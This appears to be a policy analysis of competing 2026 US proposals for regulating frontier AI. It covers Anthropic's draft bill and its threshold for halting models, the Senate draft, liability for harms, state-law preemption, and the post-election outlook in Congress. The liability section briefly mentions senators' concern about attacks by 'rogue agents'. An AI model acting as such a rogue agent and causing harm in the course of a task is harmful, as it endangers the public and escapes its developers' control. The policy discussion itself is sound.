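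This is more than Anthropic was willing to accept in California in 2024. But the standard for halting a model is hard to meet. If a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, but a judge might well decide that a disaster so unlikely isn't a near-term risk. The power to halt a model would be most useful when a danger was already obvious, and by then the developer would probably want to stop anyway.

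The two plans also differ in whether a model can be available while the company and the government are in dispute. Under the Senate draft, as reported, the government could block a release and leave the company to challenge the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay in use until the Commerce Department persuaded a judge to stop it. A judge can act within days in an emergency, but the department would first need enough evidence to convince someone with no technical training. Anthropic's approach has the advantage of protecting a company from an official with a grudge, which Anthropic would understandably want given its complaints about the government.

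Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* raises another objection, that developers could end up paying the evaluators. Illinois's audits have the same weakness. Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policies it had been recommending since June.

Both plans would rely on the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. The department has also had trouble policing the companies that make AI chips. According to a New York Times report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), its agents spent months investigating a chip buyer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said Commerce had followed the proper procedure. Even so, Commerce would have the same conflicting duties as the offshore drilling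 agency and the old Atomic Energy Commission.

### Would victims still be able to sue?

Only two of the four plans are mainly about liability. Several senators from both parties wanted makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, arguing that this would give them more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

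Criminal liability could help deter firms that can't pay damages, because the threat of prison doesn't depend on how much money the company has left. But serious crimes usually require proof of what the defendant knew, and if executives could go to prison for ignoring a warning, some would prefer not to receive any. To address this, Ramakrishnan would have independent examiners look for the dangers, and neither liability proposal is a substitute for that.

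Making lawsuits easier would help people like the Raines more than companies like Hugging Face, which already had a reasonable claim and didn't want to sue. It also wouldn't give a developer enough money to pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would both override some state laws, and their exact wording could affect lawsuits. Anthropic's would override certain state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If it overrode only those rules, it would probably leave ordinary negligence claims intact. The Senate draft would override state AI laws more generally. If that included California's ban on defendants arguing that the AI acted on its own, victims could find it harder to win their cases.

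A federal duty of care could help or hinder victims' lawsuits. If Congress preserved victims' existing rights, their lawyers could use a breach of the duty as evidence of negligence. If the duty instead replaced state law and only the government could enforce it, it would shield developers from liability. That shield would be better than the Illinois proposal because the government could block a dangerous model, but victims would depend entirely on officials to enforce the duty.

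Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of a fifth bill, the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it in November so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

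### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. When the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, Democrats will control its committees and can demand documents and testimony from AI companies (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

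Investigations will be easier than legislation. Any bill the old Congress hasn't passed by January 3 will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will still need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes a bill usually needs to pass the Senate. Trump could veto any bill that passes. He has called the danger from AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which means at least 11 Republican senators and, if every member votes, as many as 31 Republicans in the House.

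Those numbers are possible to reach, because some Republicans also want controls. Republican senators joined the September push for liability, and one of the three leaders of a new House caucus on AI safety is a Republican. The caucus plans to investigate AI malfunctions quickly and help write bills. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress for a single package that combines mandatory incident reports, the power to halt models that risk a catastrophe, and liability rules.

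Lau and colleagues point out that the states may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won the attorney general's office in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. A state attorney general can sue a developer under existing consumer protection law without waiting for Congress or for a victim who can afford to go to court.
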